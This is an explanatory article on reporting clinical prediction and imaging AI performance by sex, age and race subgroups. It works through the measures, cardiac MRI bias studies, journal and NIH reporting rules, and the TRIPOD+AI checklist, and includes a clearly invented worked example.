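# Reporting the performance of clinical prediction and imaging models by demographic subgroup

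## What a subgroup breakdown is and why it is recommended

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age and blood results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition or will develop it. Medical imaging AI does a similar job with scans and X-rays, though some of it outlines organs instead. Before a hospital relies on such a tool, researchers test it on patients whose true diagnosis they know, and they usually report a few performance figures for all patients combined. A subgroup breakdown gives the same figures separately for each group, such as women and men. Medical journals, reporting checklists and regulators increasingly call for breakdowns by sex, age, race and ethnicity.

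### The measures, on 1,000 patients

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients and a specialist then examines all of them. The specialist's diagnosis is the reference standard, the diagnosis or outcome that researchers treat as the truth when they evaluate a model. The specialist finds the condition in 100 patients, so its prevalence (the share of a group that has it) is 10%. The model gives every patient a risk score, and the hospital flags everyone who scores above a chosen cut-off, called the threshold.

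| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 720 of 900, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 80 of 260, or 31%. It is low because far more patients lack the condition than have it, so the 180 flagged by mistake outnumber the 80 flagged correctly.

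Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, do these calculations for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in their data, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of these women and 164 of the 460 whose tumours were benign. Its sensitivity was therefore 95%, its specificity 64% and its positive predictive value 72%. A different threshold would change all three figures. Choosing one is a medical judgement, because a surgeon who adopts 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one.

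Two further measures, the AUC and calibration, need the scores themselves. The AUC compares every patient who has the condition with every patient who does not, which makes 90,000 pairs in the table above. It is the share of pairs in which the patient with the condition has the higher score, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on ranking, so a model can have a good AUC and badly wrong probabilities. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but would put even women at extremely high risk below the threshold for advanced surgery. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs, detects this kind of error. In the ADNEX data, 23% more tumours were malignant than the model had predicted.

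Now split the 1,000 patients by sex.

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| With the condition | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| With the condition and flagged | 22 | 58 | 80 |
| Without the condition and flagged | 92 | 88 | 180 |
| Sensitivity | 55% | 97% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 19% | 40% | 31% |

This is a subgroup breakdown. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Progress and Prospects for Fairness in Healthcare and Medical Image Analysis*, describe the procedure as splitting the data, scoring each group, and measuring the disparity. Here sensitivity is 42 percentage points lower in women, because the model misses 18 of the 40 women with the condition and 2 of the 60 men with it. The first table gave no indication of this difference. Specificity is the same in both sexes. The positive predictive value is lower in women,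 partly because the model catches fewer of their cases and partly because fewer women have the condition.

Overall calibration can hide differences between subgroups in the same way. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10% for 500 women and 500 men, which amounts to 50 cases in each group. If 40 cases occur among the women and 60 among the men, the model overestimates risk in women and underestimates it in men, even though the overall total of 100 predicted cases matches the number that occur.

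### Who took part, how the model did, and whether the difference is real

Many papers only describe who was in the study, such as 500 women and 500 men, and give an average age. Readers can easily mistake this demographic description for a subgroup breakdown, but it doesn't show how well the model performed in either group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of commercial radiology AI in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* and found that 392 of 545 gave patient counts by group, while only 77 gave both counts and results.

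A breakdown alone does not show whether the groups differ by more than chance. The women's sensitivity of 55% is based on 40 women with the condition. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 40% to 69%, and the men's runs from about 89% to 99%, so chance is a poor explanation for this gap. With a tenth as many patients, only four women would have the condition, and a different result for one of them would change the women's sensitivity by 25 points. An interaction test is the right tool because it tests the difference between the groups directly. Testing each group separately against a benchmark is a common but poor substitute, since a model can pass in men and fail in women merely because the study had fewer women.

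The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. Under its draft guidance of January 2025, a manufacturer that makes a specific claim about a subgroup needs enough patients in that group for a statistically significant result. Without such a claim, the manufacturer need only try to include "reasonable numbers" from each group, so that the results have some meaning.

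### How far an average can hide a group

The overall sensitivity is a weighted average. If a group makes up a share *x* of the patients with the condition, then

overall = *x* × (group's sensitivity) + (1 − *x*) × (everyone else's sensitivity).

Everyone else's sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. Put it at 100%, so that all the misses fall in the one group, and solve:

lowest possible sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − overall) / *x*.

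In the example, the model missed 20 of the 100 patients with the condition, and 40 of those 100 were women. If all 20 missed patients had been women, sensitivity among women would have been 50%. The formula gives a negative number when the model missed more patients in total than the group has with the condition, in which case the group's lowest possible sensitivity is zero.

Walston and colleagues apply the formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial product that reads chest X-rays. They collected 64 sensitivity values from 27 studies. The average sensitivity was 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. By the formula, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of the patients, the typical share of Asian patients in the datasets they reviewed, sensitivity could be as low as zero.

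There is a catch in this calculation. The 47% is the women's share of everyone tested, whereas misses can happen only among patients who have the disease. The example shows why it matters: women are half of the 1,000 patients, and putting *x* = 0.5 into the formula gives a floor of 60%, yet the women's actual sensitivity is 55%. The correct share is 40%. If women were also 40% of the diseased patients in the chest X-ray studies, the floor there would be 60% and not 66%. (For overall accuracy, where every patient counts, the share of the whole cohort is the right one.)

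Even with the correct share, the result is a worst case that assumes the product never misses a man, so 66% is not an estimate of how Lunit's product performs in women. But the bound does show that a single overall figure can hide much worse performance in a group, especially a small one. A group's share of the dataset determines how much the average can hide, but as Walston and colleagues note, a group with a small share can still yield a precise result if the dataset is large enough to include many of its members.

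### A breakdown that exposed a gap: heart MRI

An early and much-studied case comes from heart scans. Cardiologists measure the heart's volume and pumping by tracing its chambers on MRI images, which is slow by hand but can now be done by software. In *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2022) trained a leading outlining model, nnU-Net, on scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They used 5,660 participants without known heart disease, 4,410 for training and tuning and 1,250 for testing. Experts had traced every heart by hand without knowing the person's race or sex. The researchers scored the model with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between its outline and the expert's, from 0 (no overlap) to 100 (a perfect match).

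| Group | Training and tuning | Test | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,299 | 655 | 91.35 |
| Women | 2,111 | 595 | 91.32 |
| White | 3,570 | 1,025 | 92.39 |
| Asian | 313 | 83 | 88.29 |
| Black | 190 | 47 | 86.02 |
| Other | 144 | 34 | 85.96 |
| Mixed | 136 | 34 | 84.49 |
| Chinese | 87 | 27 | 83.77 |
| All | 4,410 | 1,250 | 91.28 |

The overall score lies about a point below the white score, because white participants made up 82% of the test set. Between the sexes there is no gap worth mentioning. Between white and Chinese participants there is one of more than eight points. The scores also fall in exactly the order of the training counts, from 3,570 down to 87. (The published figures contain small slips. The six racial groups in the training data add up to 4,440, and the overall score is a shade below that of both sexes. Neither comes near to explaining a gap of this size.)

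At the third level, Puyol-Antón and colleagues found that the model's performance on each racial group differed from its performance on the rest of the test set, after correction for 28 comparisons. The differences remained after they adjusted for age, body size, blood pressure, heart volumes, diabetes, smoking and the centre that did the tracing, among other factors. They attributed the gap to the training data, which was balanced by sex but heavily unbalanced by race.

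They also began to examine whether a difference of a few points in overlap matters to a patient. Doctors classify heart failure by ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Using a second model, trained on diseased hearts as well, they compared the classes based on the software's outlines with those based on the experts'. For the most severe category, the software disagreed with the experts in 4 of 107 white patients (3.7%) and 10 of 43 patients from the other groups (23.3%). The direction fits the Dice scores, but the numbers are too small to support much more, and only four of the 43 were Chinese.

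The breakdown led to a search for the cause. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR*, matched 218 Black and 218 white participants by age and sex and trained a second kind of model to predict race from a single scan. It was right 96% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 55%, close to chance, when the image was cropped tightly around the heart. When only the heart was blurred out, it was still 91%. So the difference between the groups lay mostly outside the heart, in features such as the fat under the skin and imaging artefacts. Training the outlining model on cropped images narrowed the gap between Black and white participants but did not close it.

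In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) tested remedies for racial bias in models that outline the heart on scans. They deliberately trained a model on 15 Black and 4,221 white participants, and it reached median Dice scores of 84.6 for Black participants and 89.6 for white participants. Showing the model the 15 Black participants' scans far more often brought the scores to 89.1 and 89.4. A two-stage system, in which one model finds the heart and a second outlines it on the cropped image, reached 93.7 and 95.9. The gap between groups was larger with the two-stage system, at 2.2 points compared with 0.3, but both groups scored higher. Ranking the two remedies by the gap alone would therefore favour the one that performed worse for both groups.

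The same researchers ran the original, unremedied model on 84 patients from a London hospital and found scores of 87.9 for the 54 Black patients and 88.6 for the 30 white patients. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.093). Because scores varied little between patients, a five-point gap would very probably have shown up even in a group this small, but a one-point gap could well have gone undetected.

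### The reasons for asking

The first reason is safety. The FDA draft says that when a manufacturer evaluates a device only in the total population, acceptable results in some groups may mask poor results in others, and that a device that performs poorly in a group could be unsafe for that group. The device may then be approved for a narrower use.

The FDA also recommends breakdowns because a model can learn features peculiar to its training data, such as the marks of a particular scanner or clinic, that have nothing to do with the disease. If patients from different groups tend to come from different clinics, the resulting errors will affect some groups more than others, and a single overall score is a poor way to detect this. A breakdown therefore partly tests whether a model will keep working on new patients. Walston and colleagues argue similarly that researchers should report demographic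 data even when they expect no variation between groups, because a model does not necessarily learn the biases that people would anticipate. The heart scans support this, since few cardiologists would have guessed that fat under the skin could affect the outline of a ventricle.

Puyol-Antón and colleagues recommend that every new publication on an AI tool report performance by group. Their main reason is equity, meaning that the benefits of medical AI should be shared fairly across race and sex. Xu and colleagues add that models may amplify existing health disparities. Safety depends on whether a group's own score is good enough, while equity depends on how that score compares with other groups' scores. The two-stage heart system does well on safety and less well on equity.

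Subgroup breakdowns also help hospitals choose a tool. The FDA draft recommends that a device's labelling explain its performance across important subgroups, and it includes the administrators who decide on deployment among the device's users. Walston and colleagues argue that regulatory approval is no substitute for a breakdown, because it indicates that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, not that it is unbiased for any particular group. With a breakdown, a hospital can estimate how well a model would work for its own patients. The model in the example has an overall sensitivity of 80%, but it would catch about 63% of cases at a hospital where women are four in five of the patients with the condition.

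## How medical journals report sex, age, race and ethnicity

Medical journals required authors to describe their patients long before AI papers appeared. The same rules now apply to the studies of prediction models and imaging AI that these journals publish. The rules are detailed about reporting who took part and how researchers classified them, but much looser about reporting results for each group.

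### What authors have to state

The JAMA Network, the group of journals around the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, has the most detailed rules on reporting race and ethnicity. Three of its editors, Flanagin, Frey and Christiansen (2021), published them in *Updated Guidance on the Reporting of Race and Ethnicity*. Authors should state in the Methods section who classified the participants and from what source, such as the participants' own answers, an investigator's observation or a health record. They should explain why they collected the data and say if a funder required it. They should name the specific categories, list them alphabetically, and report them in the Results section.

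Flanagin and colleagues consider the label "other" uninformative and possibly pejorative, and want authors to use it only if the database or questionnaire already had it as a formal category. Authors must then list the groups it includes, and editors should query any who do not. A study that followed all of this guidance might report that patients chose their own race on the registration form, that the funder required the question, and that the 12 people under "other" were eight American Indian and four Native Hawaiian patients.

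The editors also advise against comparing white patients with "non-White" patients. The heart-scan researchers made such a comparison for heart-failure categories, and it revealed almost nothing about Chinese patients, whose hearts the software had outlined least accurately.

In *Comparison of Reporting Race and Ethnicity in Medical Journals*, Flanagin, Cintron and colleagues checked whether authors followed the guidance. They compared 249 articles published in three JAMA Network journals in early 2019, in the three months before the guidance, and in early 2022. Between the last two periods, the share of articles listing categories alphabetically rose from 17% to 93%, the largest increase, and this was the easiest rule to follow. Among articles that reported race, the share explaining how the researchers determined it rose from 50% to 74%. The share reporting race at all rose only from 55%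 to 67%, and with about 80 articles in each period, that rise could be due to chance. In 2022, half of the articles (43 of 86) both reported race and explained how the researchers determined it.

Many journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, ICMJE says authors should "at a minimum" give descriptive data on age, sex, ethnicity and other relevant variables. They should define how they determined race or ethnicity, justify its relevance, and explain its absence if they did not collect it. Authors should also routinely report data separately by variables "such as age and sex", or explain their compelling reasons for not doing so. ICMJE does not list race among these examples. The January 2026 update (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI in publishing and listed no change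 to demographic reporting.

For sex and gender, ICMJE refers authors to the SAGER guidelines, which Heidari, Babor and colleagues (2016) present in *Sex and Gender Equity in Research*. The guidelines define sex by biological attributes and gender by social roles and identity. Authors should state whether they established sex by self-report, physical examination or genetic test. "Where appropriate", they should present results separately by sex and gender, and publish these analyses whatever the outcome. Authors who did no such analysis should give the reason. In support of the guidelines, Heidari and colleagues note that eight of ten prescription drugs withdrawn from the US market between 1997 and 2001 had done more harm to women than to men. When the SAGER panel surveyed journal editors and others in publishing, three quarters of the respondents in its main samples were either unsure about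 making sex and gender a requirement in their instructions to authors or unwilling to do so.

### The NIH rules and the changes since 2024

Demographic tables are routine largely because of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major public funder of medical research. US law requires NIH applicants who propose to study people to address the inclusion of women and minorities. Since January 2019, NIH's *Inclusion Across the Lifespan Policy* has also required them to justify exclusions by age. Researchers therefore already have the demographic counts when they write the paper.

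NIH went further for phase 3 trials, the large trials that test whether a treatment works. In 1993 it required these trials to include women and minorities in a way that let researchers validly analyse differences in the treatment's effect between groups. Heidari and colleagues credit this requirement with much of the later progress in women's participation.

Under the new administration, NIH's inclusion policy still requires researchers to report sex, race or ethnicity, and age. A revision that took effect in August 2025 changed NIH's terms for sex to match an executive order, but NIH (2025) describes the policy as "substantially unchanged". In May 2026 NIH (2026) published enrolment figures for the 2025 fiscal year by the same categories.

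The race and ethnicity categories are less settled. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the standards that federal agencies use. OMB adopted them in 1977, let people choose more than one race from 1997, and in 2024 merged race and ethnicity into one question and added a Middle Eastern and North African category (Grossi, 2026). The older standards counted most people in that category as white. OMB (2025) confirmed that the 2024 revision still applied but gave agencies until March 2026 to submit plans for adopting it. OMB (2026) then extended that deadline by a year. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that officials had also considered not using the new categories.

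Other parts of the government have pulled back further. In January 2025 the FDA removed from its website a draft guidance, separate from its draft on AI devices, under which clinical trial sponsors would have set enrolment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age group. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity, starting with the 2030 census, and called race an "immaterial" personal characteristic. The American Community Survey, a separate sample survey, would keep its demographic questions, but Grossi notes that most government and private surveys rely on the full census count to make their own samples representative.

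Researchers can still calculate a model's sensitivity in Black patients, which takes only a diagnosis, a model output and a recorded race for each patient. Census data matter for judging whether a study's patients resemble the population, which ICMJE asks authors to comment on, and for estimating how common a disease is in each group.

### Why papers describe patients and rarely break down results

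A typical paper that follows these rules has a table describing its patients by sex, age and race, but no table of results for those groups. The rules require the description almost without exception, but they ask for separate results only "where appropriate" or unless there are "compelling reasons" not to give them. The JAMA Network's detailed instructions on race concern how authors classify and name people. An editor can quickly check whether a paper gives the source of its race data, but needs judgement to decide whether a missing breakdown was justified.

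NIH imposes the strongest requirement to analyse results by demographic group, but it covers treatment effects in phase 3 trials. It does not apply to a study that runs a model on old chest X-rays, because the study tests no treatment. The demographic table is also more useful in trials, where readers use it to check that randomisation produced similar groups and that the participants resemble their own patients. In a model study, it serves only the second purpose.

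Describing a study's participants is also easy and never embarrassing. The researchers in the 1,000-patient example can count their women in seconds. If they report the model's sensitivity for women, they also have to report its wide confidence interval and perhaps an awkward gap between women and men. Researchers running trials show the same reluctance, despite the NIH policy. Heidari and colleagues cite a review of cardiovascular treatment trials in which only a third of those that recruited both sexes reported an analysis by gender. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for prediction models, is more direct about results by group.

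### How ophthalmology AI studies did

Ophthalmology adopted AI early, and its journals show how authors report demographics under the general rules. For *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies*, Ong, Hicks and colleagues (2026) searched 15 highly cited ophthalmology journals for work published between June 2020 and June 2023. They screened 1,005 articles and kept 268 that developed AI with patients' data. They also looked separately at the 74 that included US data, because people understand race and ethnicity differently in other countries.

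| Characteristic | All 268 studies | 74 studies with US data | US-data studies that explained how they assessed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 122 (45.5%) | 33 (44.6%) | 13 of 33 |
| Gender | 35 (13.1%) | 4 (5.4%) | 0 of 4 |
| Race | 96 (35.8%), counted together with ethnicity and ancestry | 21 (28.4%) | 10 of 21 |
| Ethnicity | counted with race | 10 (13.5%) | 1 of 10 |

Of the 74 studies that used US data, 21 (28.4%) reported race. The paper's table gives this percentage, but its running text misprints it as 48.31%, and 21 is not 48.31% of any whole number of studies. That percentage and the 4.5% printed for gender are probably left over from an earlier count of 89 studies, since 43/89 is 48.31% and 4/89 is 4.5%. On the corrected figure, only ten of the 74 studies (14%) reported race and also explained how they had assessed it.

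A second problem affects the paper's account of change over time. Among 90 studies with NIH funding, the share reporting race appears to jump from 11% in 2020 to 72% in 2021, then drop to 18% in 2022. Ong and colleagues suggest that attention to health equity during the pandemic may have raised it briefly. But 72% of the 31 NIH-funded studies from 2021 is about 22 studies, and only 20 studies from that year in the full sample reported race, ethnicity or ancestry at all. The spike therefore looks wrong, though the overall totals look sound.

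Ong and colleagues counted a study as reporting a characteristic if its authors stated that they had collected it. They did not examine how many studies gave accuracy by group, so a paper could meet all their criteria without giving any subgroup results.

### What the categories do to a breakdown

Even if more papers published breakdowns, each figure's accuracy would depend on how accurately patients were labeled, so it matters who classified them, as the JAMA Network asks. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 60% in Black patients and 90% in white patients, at a hospital where clerks enter race by looking at people. If a fifth of the patients recorded as Black are in fact white, the recorded group's sensitivity is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66%. If one in 20 of those recorded as white are in fact Black, the white figure falls to 88.5%. The measured gap is then 22.5 points instead of 30,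 assuming that clerks make their mistakes independently of whether the model misses the disease. Random errors of this kind mix the two groups, so they tend to hide a gap and seldom create one.

Broad categories cause a similar problem. Flanagin and colleagues point out that "Asian" can cover people from Cambodia, India, Japan and many other countries, and they prefer naming the specific country or region when researchers know it. The heart-scan study reported Chinese participants, who had an overlap score of 83.8, separately from other Asian participants, who scored 88.3. If it had used a single Asian category, as US studies usually do, the table would have shown one score of 87.2 for all 110 people and hidden the lowest score of any group in the study.

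Sex and age raise a milder form of the same issue. It may be unclear whether a hospital record lists a patient's sex or gender identity, and an age band such as "over 65" groups a fit 66-year-old with a frail 90-year-old.

Even an accurate race label often stands in for something else. Skin pigment can affect how a rash looks in a photograph, but people who share a racial label vary widely in skin tone, so a study of skin images would do better to measure skin tone directly. Differences in outcome by race may also reflect poverty or access to care, which is why Flanagin and colleagues want socioeconomic data reported alongside race. They add that genetic ancestry may be more informative than race about disease risk. A gap between racial groups therefore doesn't show its own cause. It took a separate study to trace the gap in the heart scans mostly to features outside the heart.

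Missing labels are easier to overlook because patients without them drop out of the table. Imagine 100 Black patients with a condition, of whom 30 have no race on record. If the model detects the condition in 56 of the other 70, the table will show a sensitivity of 80%. Depending on the unrecorded 30, the true figure could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. The range would matter less if race were missing at random, but staff may find it harder to ask the sickest patients. Authors can at least add a row for patients with no recorded race and report the model's performance on them.

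Race and ethnicity are missing especially often from image datasets. Paul Yi, a radiologist at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, studied 23 public chest X-ray datasets and found race or ethnicity reported for only 17%, according to Carey, in *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias*. Carey describes this as 17% of participants, but it may be 17% of datasets, since four of 23 is also 17%. Researchers cannot later break down a model's performance by race if its test images come without that information.

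According to Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology*, Yi, Jeremias Sulam and colleagues observed in *Radiology* in 2025 that people identify their own gender and race, that people of two races add ambiguity, and that concepts of race and ethnicity do not necessarily translate from one society to another. The British heart-scan data, for example, list "Chinese" separately from "Asian", whereas the US "Asian" category includes both groups. Two studies that each report a sensitivity for "Asian patients" may therefore have tested different populations, and pooling their results would be a mistake. Categories also change within a country, as they did in the US in 1997 and 2024, so a hospital's older and newer records may classify the same patient differently.

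Yi and colleagues want a consensus panel to define the demographic categories and keep the reporting standards up to date. They recommend that datasets routinely include age, sex, race and ethnicity, within privacy rules, and that journals require more demographic detail in papers on AI models. They also ask for the hospital site, the scanner's make and model, and whether the patient was an inpatient. These last details may be the most useful for interpreting a breakdown, because they let researchers test whether a gap between racial groups reflects differences between hospitals or scanners.

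### Whether to use racial categories at all

Some critics would drop the categories altogether. Their best argument, which the JAMA Network's editors accept, is that race has no biological meaning. Sorting patients by race can suggest that it does. Doctors long used a formula that estimated kidney function differently for Black adults, and Flanagin and colleagues cite it as an example of a crude racial division that can cause harm. They also note that the belief that cystic fibrosis and sickle cell disease belong to particular populations has led doctors to underdiagnose them in others. The US administration also makes a legal argument, calling racial categories arbitrary and citing the Supreme Court's decision on admissions at Harvard.

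Supporters of the categories reply that unequal care cannot be detected without them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), Vi Le and Melanie Klein give an example. About 85,000 Black and 520,000 white Americans died of heart disease in 2023, so the raw counts suggest a mainly white problem. Dividing by the number of people in each group gives a death rate 21% higher among Black Americans. Racial data can also reveal problems among white Americans. The sociologist Paul Starr, in a commentary reported by Grossi, argues that without such data many people would have assumed that rising death rates among white adults without a college education applied mostly to minorities.

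The two sides are partly talking about different uses of race. The kidney formula took a patient's race as an input and changed that patient's result. A subgroup breakdown uses race only after the model has made its predictions, to check whether it fails some people more often. The label doesn't change anyone's care, so a person can reject the formula and still want the breakdown. The claim that race is a social category even supports the case for the breakdown, since social treatment is one reason patients attend different hospitals and are scanned on different machines.

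The rest of the objection concerns how people read the results. A gap between racial groups does not show that the groups differ biologically, but readers may assume it does if the author leaves it unexplained. Misrecorded labels and merged groups tend to make gaps look smaller. A large difference found with crude categories, as in the heart scans, is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but similar scores across those categories are much weaker evidence that the model works equally well for everyone.

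## The TRIPOD+AI checklist for clinical prediction studies

TRIPOD+AI, published in the *BMJ* in April 2024, is a checklist of what researchers should report when they build or test a clinical prediction model. The journal rules on race and sex apply to medical research in general, but TRIPOD+AI is specific to model studies, and one of its items is to report results by subgroup.

### How experts made the checklist

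TRIPOD stands for Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis. The original 2015 version had 37 entries and dealt mainly with regression, which uses statistical formulas to combine a patient's risk factors into one estimate. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a checklist that covers both regression and machine learning, and they tell authors to stop using the old one. They also included fairness throughout the checklist because the 2015 version had omitted it or left it implicit.

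The organisers began with 65 candidate items drawn from the old checklist, other guidelines for AI studies and reviews of how poorly researchers had reported earlier models. In spring 2021 they invited 292 people, including statisticians, doctors, machine learning researchers and journal editors, to rate the items, and 170 responded. Items that at least 70% rated desirable or essential went through unchanged, and the organisers reworded, merged or dropped the rest. In a second round that winter, 200 people saw the earlier ratings and judged 59 items. After a meeting with nine patients and members of the public, 28 people met online in July 2022 and voted on the 17 items that most needed discussion. The final checklist has 27 items, several split into parts, for a total of 52 entries.

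Of the 200 people in the second round, 123 were in Europe, 56 in North America, three in South America and one in Africa. This may matter for the items on demographic groups, since the groups that receive worse care differ by country.

### The items on demographic groups

Collins and colleagues list 12 of the checklist's 52 entries as related to fairness. They also published the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024), which explains each entry in a few bullet points. The entries would apply, for example, to a team testing a model that predicts which patients admitted with pneumonia will need intensive care within two days.

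**Item 3c** belongs in the introduction, where authors describe "any known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups". The pneumonia team would report, with references, whether Black or poorer patients in its region die of pneumonia more often. This gives the team a reason to examine particular groups later and helps readers notice if it doesn't.

**Item 20b**, on the table of participants, goes a little further than the usual demographic description by including the instruction "Report any differences across key demographic groups". A study team could follow it by showing that its Black patients were younger than its white patients or had more missing blood tests, without showing how well the model worked for Black patients. The expanded checklist weakens the instruction by saying that reporting such differences "may be useful" if they are relevant.

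**Item 12f** covers changes that researchers make to a model after testing it, "either overall or for particular sociodemographic groups or settings". If a team found that its model underestimated risk in women and raised its predictions for them, readers would need to know, because the original model's subgroup results would no longer apply to the model in use. Such a change also makes the patient's group an input to the prediction, which is what critics objected to in the kidney formula. The results for the changed model go under item 24.

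In **Item 14**, headed "Fairness", authors describe "any approaches that were used to address model fairness and their rationale". The heart-scan researchers who used the 15 Black participants' scans far more often in training would report that here. A team that used no such approaches can say so.

**Item 23a** is the only entry that requires a subgroup breakdown. Under it, authors report performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups (e.g., sociodemographic)". Collins and colleagues count this among the notable changes from 2015. Their separate 13-item checklist for abstracts includes overall performance with confidence intervals but nothing on subgroups. The pneumonia team could therefore follow the abstract checklist fully and still report a serious gap between groups only in the body of the paper.

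The remaining items concern the data and its interpretation. Authors report whether the data represent the target population (5a), whether they cleaned the data the same way for all groups (7), and the demographic characteristics of anyone who made subjective judgements about outcomes (8b) or predictors (9c). They discuss fairness when they interpret the results (25), and problems such as an unrepresentative sample among the limitations (26).

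Under item 8a, authors report whether they assessed the outcome consistently across demographic groups. Interpreting a model's performance by subgroup depends on this information. If doctors send Black patients to intensive care later than equally ill white patients, then "needed intensive care" means something different in the two groups, and some of the model's apparent errors will be errors in the reference standard, a problem known as label bias.

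### What authors still have to decide

Item 23a doesn't define a "key" subgroup. The expanded checklist gives sex and ethnicity as examples and adds the words "of interest", so authors choose which subgroups to report. A team that reports results for men and women but omits race because its hospitals record it badly can claim to have complied. A fixed list of groups would have been hard to write because racial and ethnic categories vary so much between countries. But leaving the choice to authors also lets them pick the groups after seeing the results.

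The choice of measures is almost as open. According to the expanded checklist, authors should normally report at least discrimination (how well the model ranks patients, measured by the AUC) and calibration, with a confidence interval for every measure used. It does not specify which measures they must report for each group. *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a report on a 2026 review of fairness measures in *The Lancet Digital Health*, concludes that no single measure is enough and that subgroup performance, calibration and the effect on decisions all have a role.

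Item 10 requires authors to justify that the study was large enough "to answer the research question". That question is usually about all patients together, so a study can meet item 10 even if only 12 Black patients in it have the condition. Item 21 helps somewhat, because it requires the number of participants and outcome events for each analysis. A strict editor would treat each subgroup as an analysis and insist on its counts, although the expanded checklist doesn't mention subgroups there.

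No item covers interaction tests or any other direct comparison between demographic groups. This is odd, because under items 12d and 23b, authors who examined how performance varied across hospitals or countries should explain how they measured the variation and report the results. Authors can therefore follow the checklist and still call two groups' figures "similar" without comparing them directly.

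Finally, TRIPOD+AI does not specify how large a performance gap between subgroups is acceptable. A reader who learns that sensitivity is 80% in one group and 74% in another cannot use the checklist to decide whether the difference is tolerable.

### Why a reporting guideline sets no pass mark

These omissions are partly deliberate. Collins and colleagues write that the checklist "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model" and is not a tool for appraising quality, although they also describe item 23a as a recommendation to *evaluate* performance in key subgroups. A paper can therefore follow the checklist completely while reporting a bad model. For example, a paper complies with item 23a if it reports that the model missed half the women with pneumonia who needed intensive care, and gives the counts and the confidence interval. Readers then know not to use the model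 on women.

There are good reasons to ask for disclosure without setting a pass mark. The same performance gap between groups can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. If nurses check every patient twice a day anyway, a missed flag delays care by a few hours, but if the model decides who gets a scan at all, a patient it misses may die. A checklist that covers thousands of models for different diseases can hardly set one limit for all of them. A pass mark would also tempt authors to drop the groups in which their model did badly. The checklist can instead give hospital buyers, regulators and others the figures they need to set their own limits.

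The weakness of this arrangement is that those people can only judge what the authors chose to disclose.

### The same results reported badly and well

Here is an invented results paragraph from the pneumonia study. The team tested its model on 4,000 patients, of whom 400 needed intensive care.

> The model had an AUC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.85). Its performance was similar in white patients (0.82, 0.79 to 0.85) and Black patients (0.80, 0.72 to 0.88).

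This meets the wording of item 23a, since it has an estimate, a confidence interval and a breakdown by a sociodemographic characteristic. It falls short of the expanded checklist, which also includes calibration, but an editor checking only the one-line item would probably accept it. A doctor learns little from it because it omits how many Black patients needed intensive care, how many of them the model missed at the threshold the hospital would use, and why the team chose these two groups.

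A better version starts with a table.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,000 | 400 |
| Needed intensive care | 300 | 40 |
| Cases the model predicted | 297 | 26 |
| AUC | 0.82 (0.79 to 0.85) | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.88) |
| Sensitivity | 80% (75% to 84%) | 60% (45% to 74%) |
| Specificity | 67% (65% to 69%) | 83% (79% to 87%) |

The text could then read:

> Before testing the model, we chose to compare Black and white patients, because Black patients in our region die of pneumonia more often. We also set 10 points as the largest acceptable gap in sensitivity. At our threshold, the model flagged 240 of the 300 white patients who needed intensive care and 24 of the 40 Black patients, a gap of 20 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 36). The model underestimated risk in Black patients. We had too few Black patients to show whether the true gap exceeds 10 points. The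 other 600 patients included 400 from smaller groups, among whom the model flagged 31 of 40 cases, and 200 with no recorded race, among whom it flagged 15 of 20.

Both versions describe the same model. The AUC barely differs between the groups because the model ranks Black patients nearly as well as white ones. But it gives Black patients lower scores overall, so fewer of them cross the threshold, which lowers their sensitivity and raises their specificity. If the model had the same sensitivity for Black patients as for white ones, it would have caught 32 of the 40 cases instead of 24.

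The better version also makes clearer what the team doesn't know. The confidence interval for the gap excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for all of it, but the interval includes gaps both smaller and larger than the team's limit of 10 points. The team set that limit in advance. TRIPOD+AI does not require this, but without the limit readers could not tell whether the team considered a gap of 20 points a failure.

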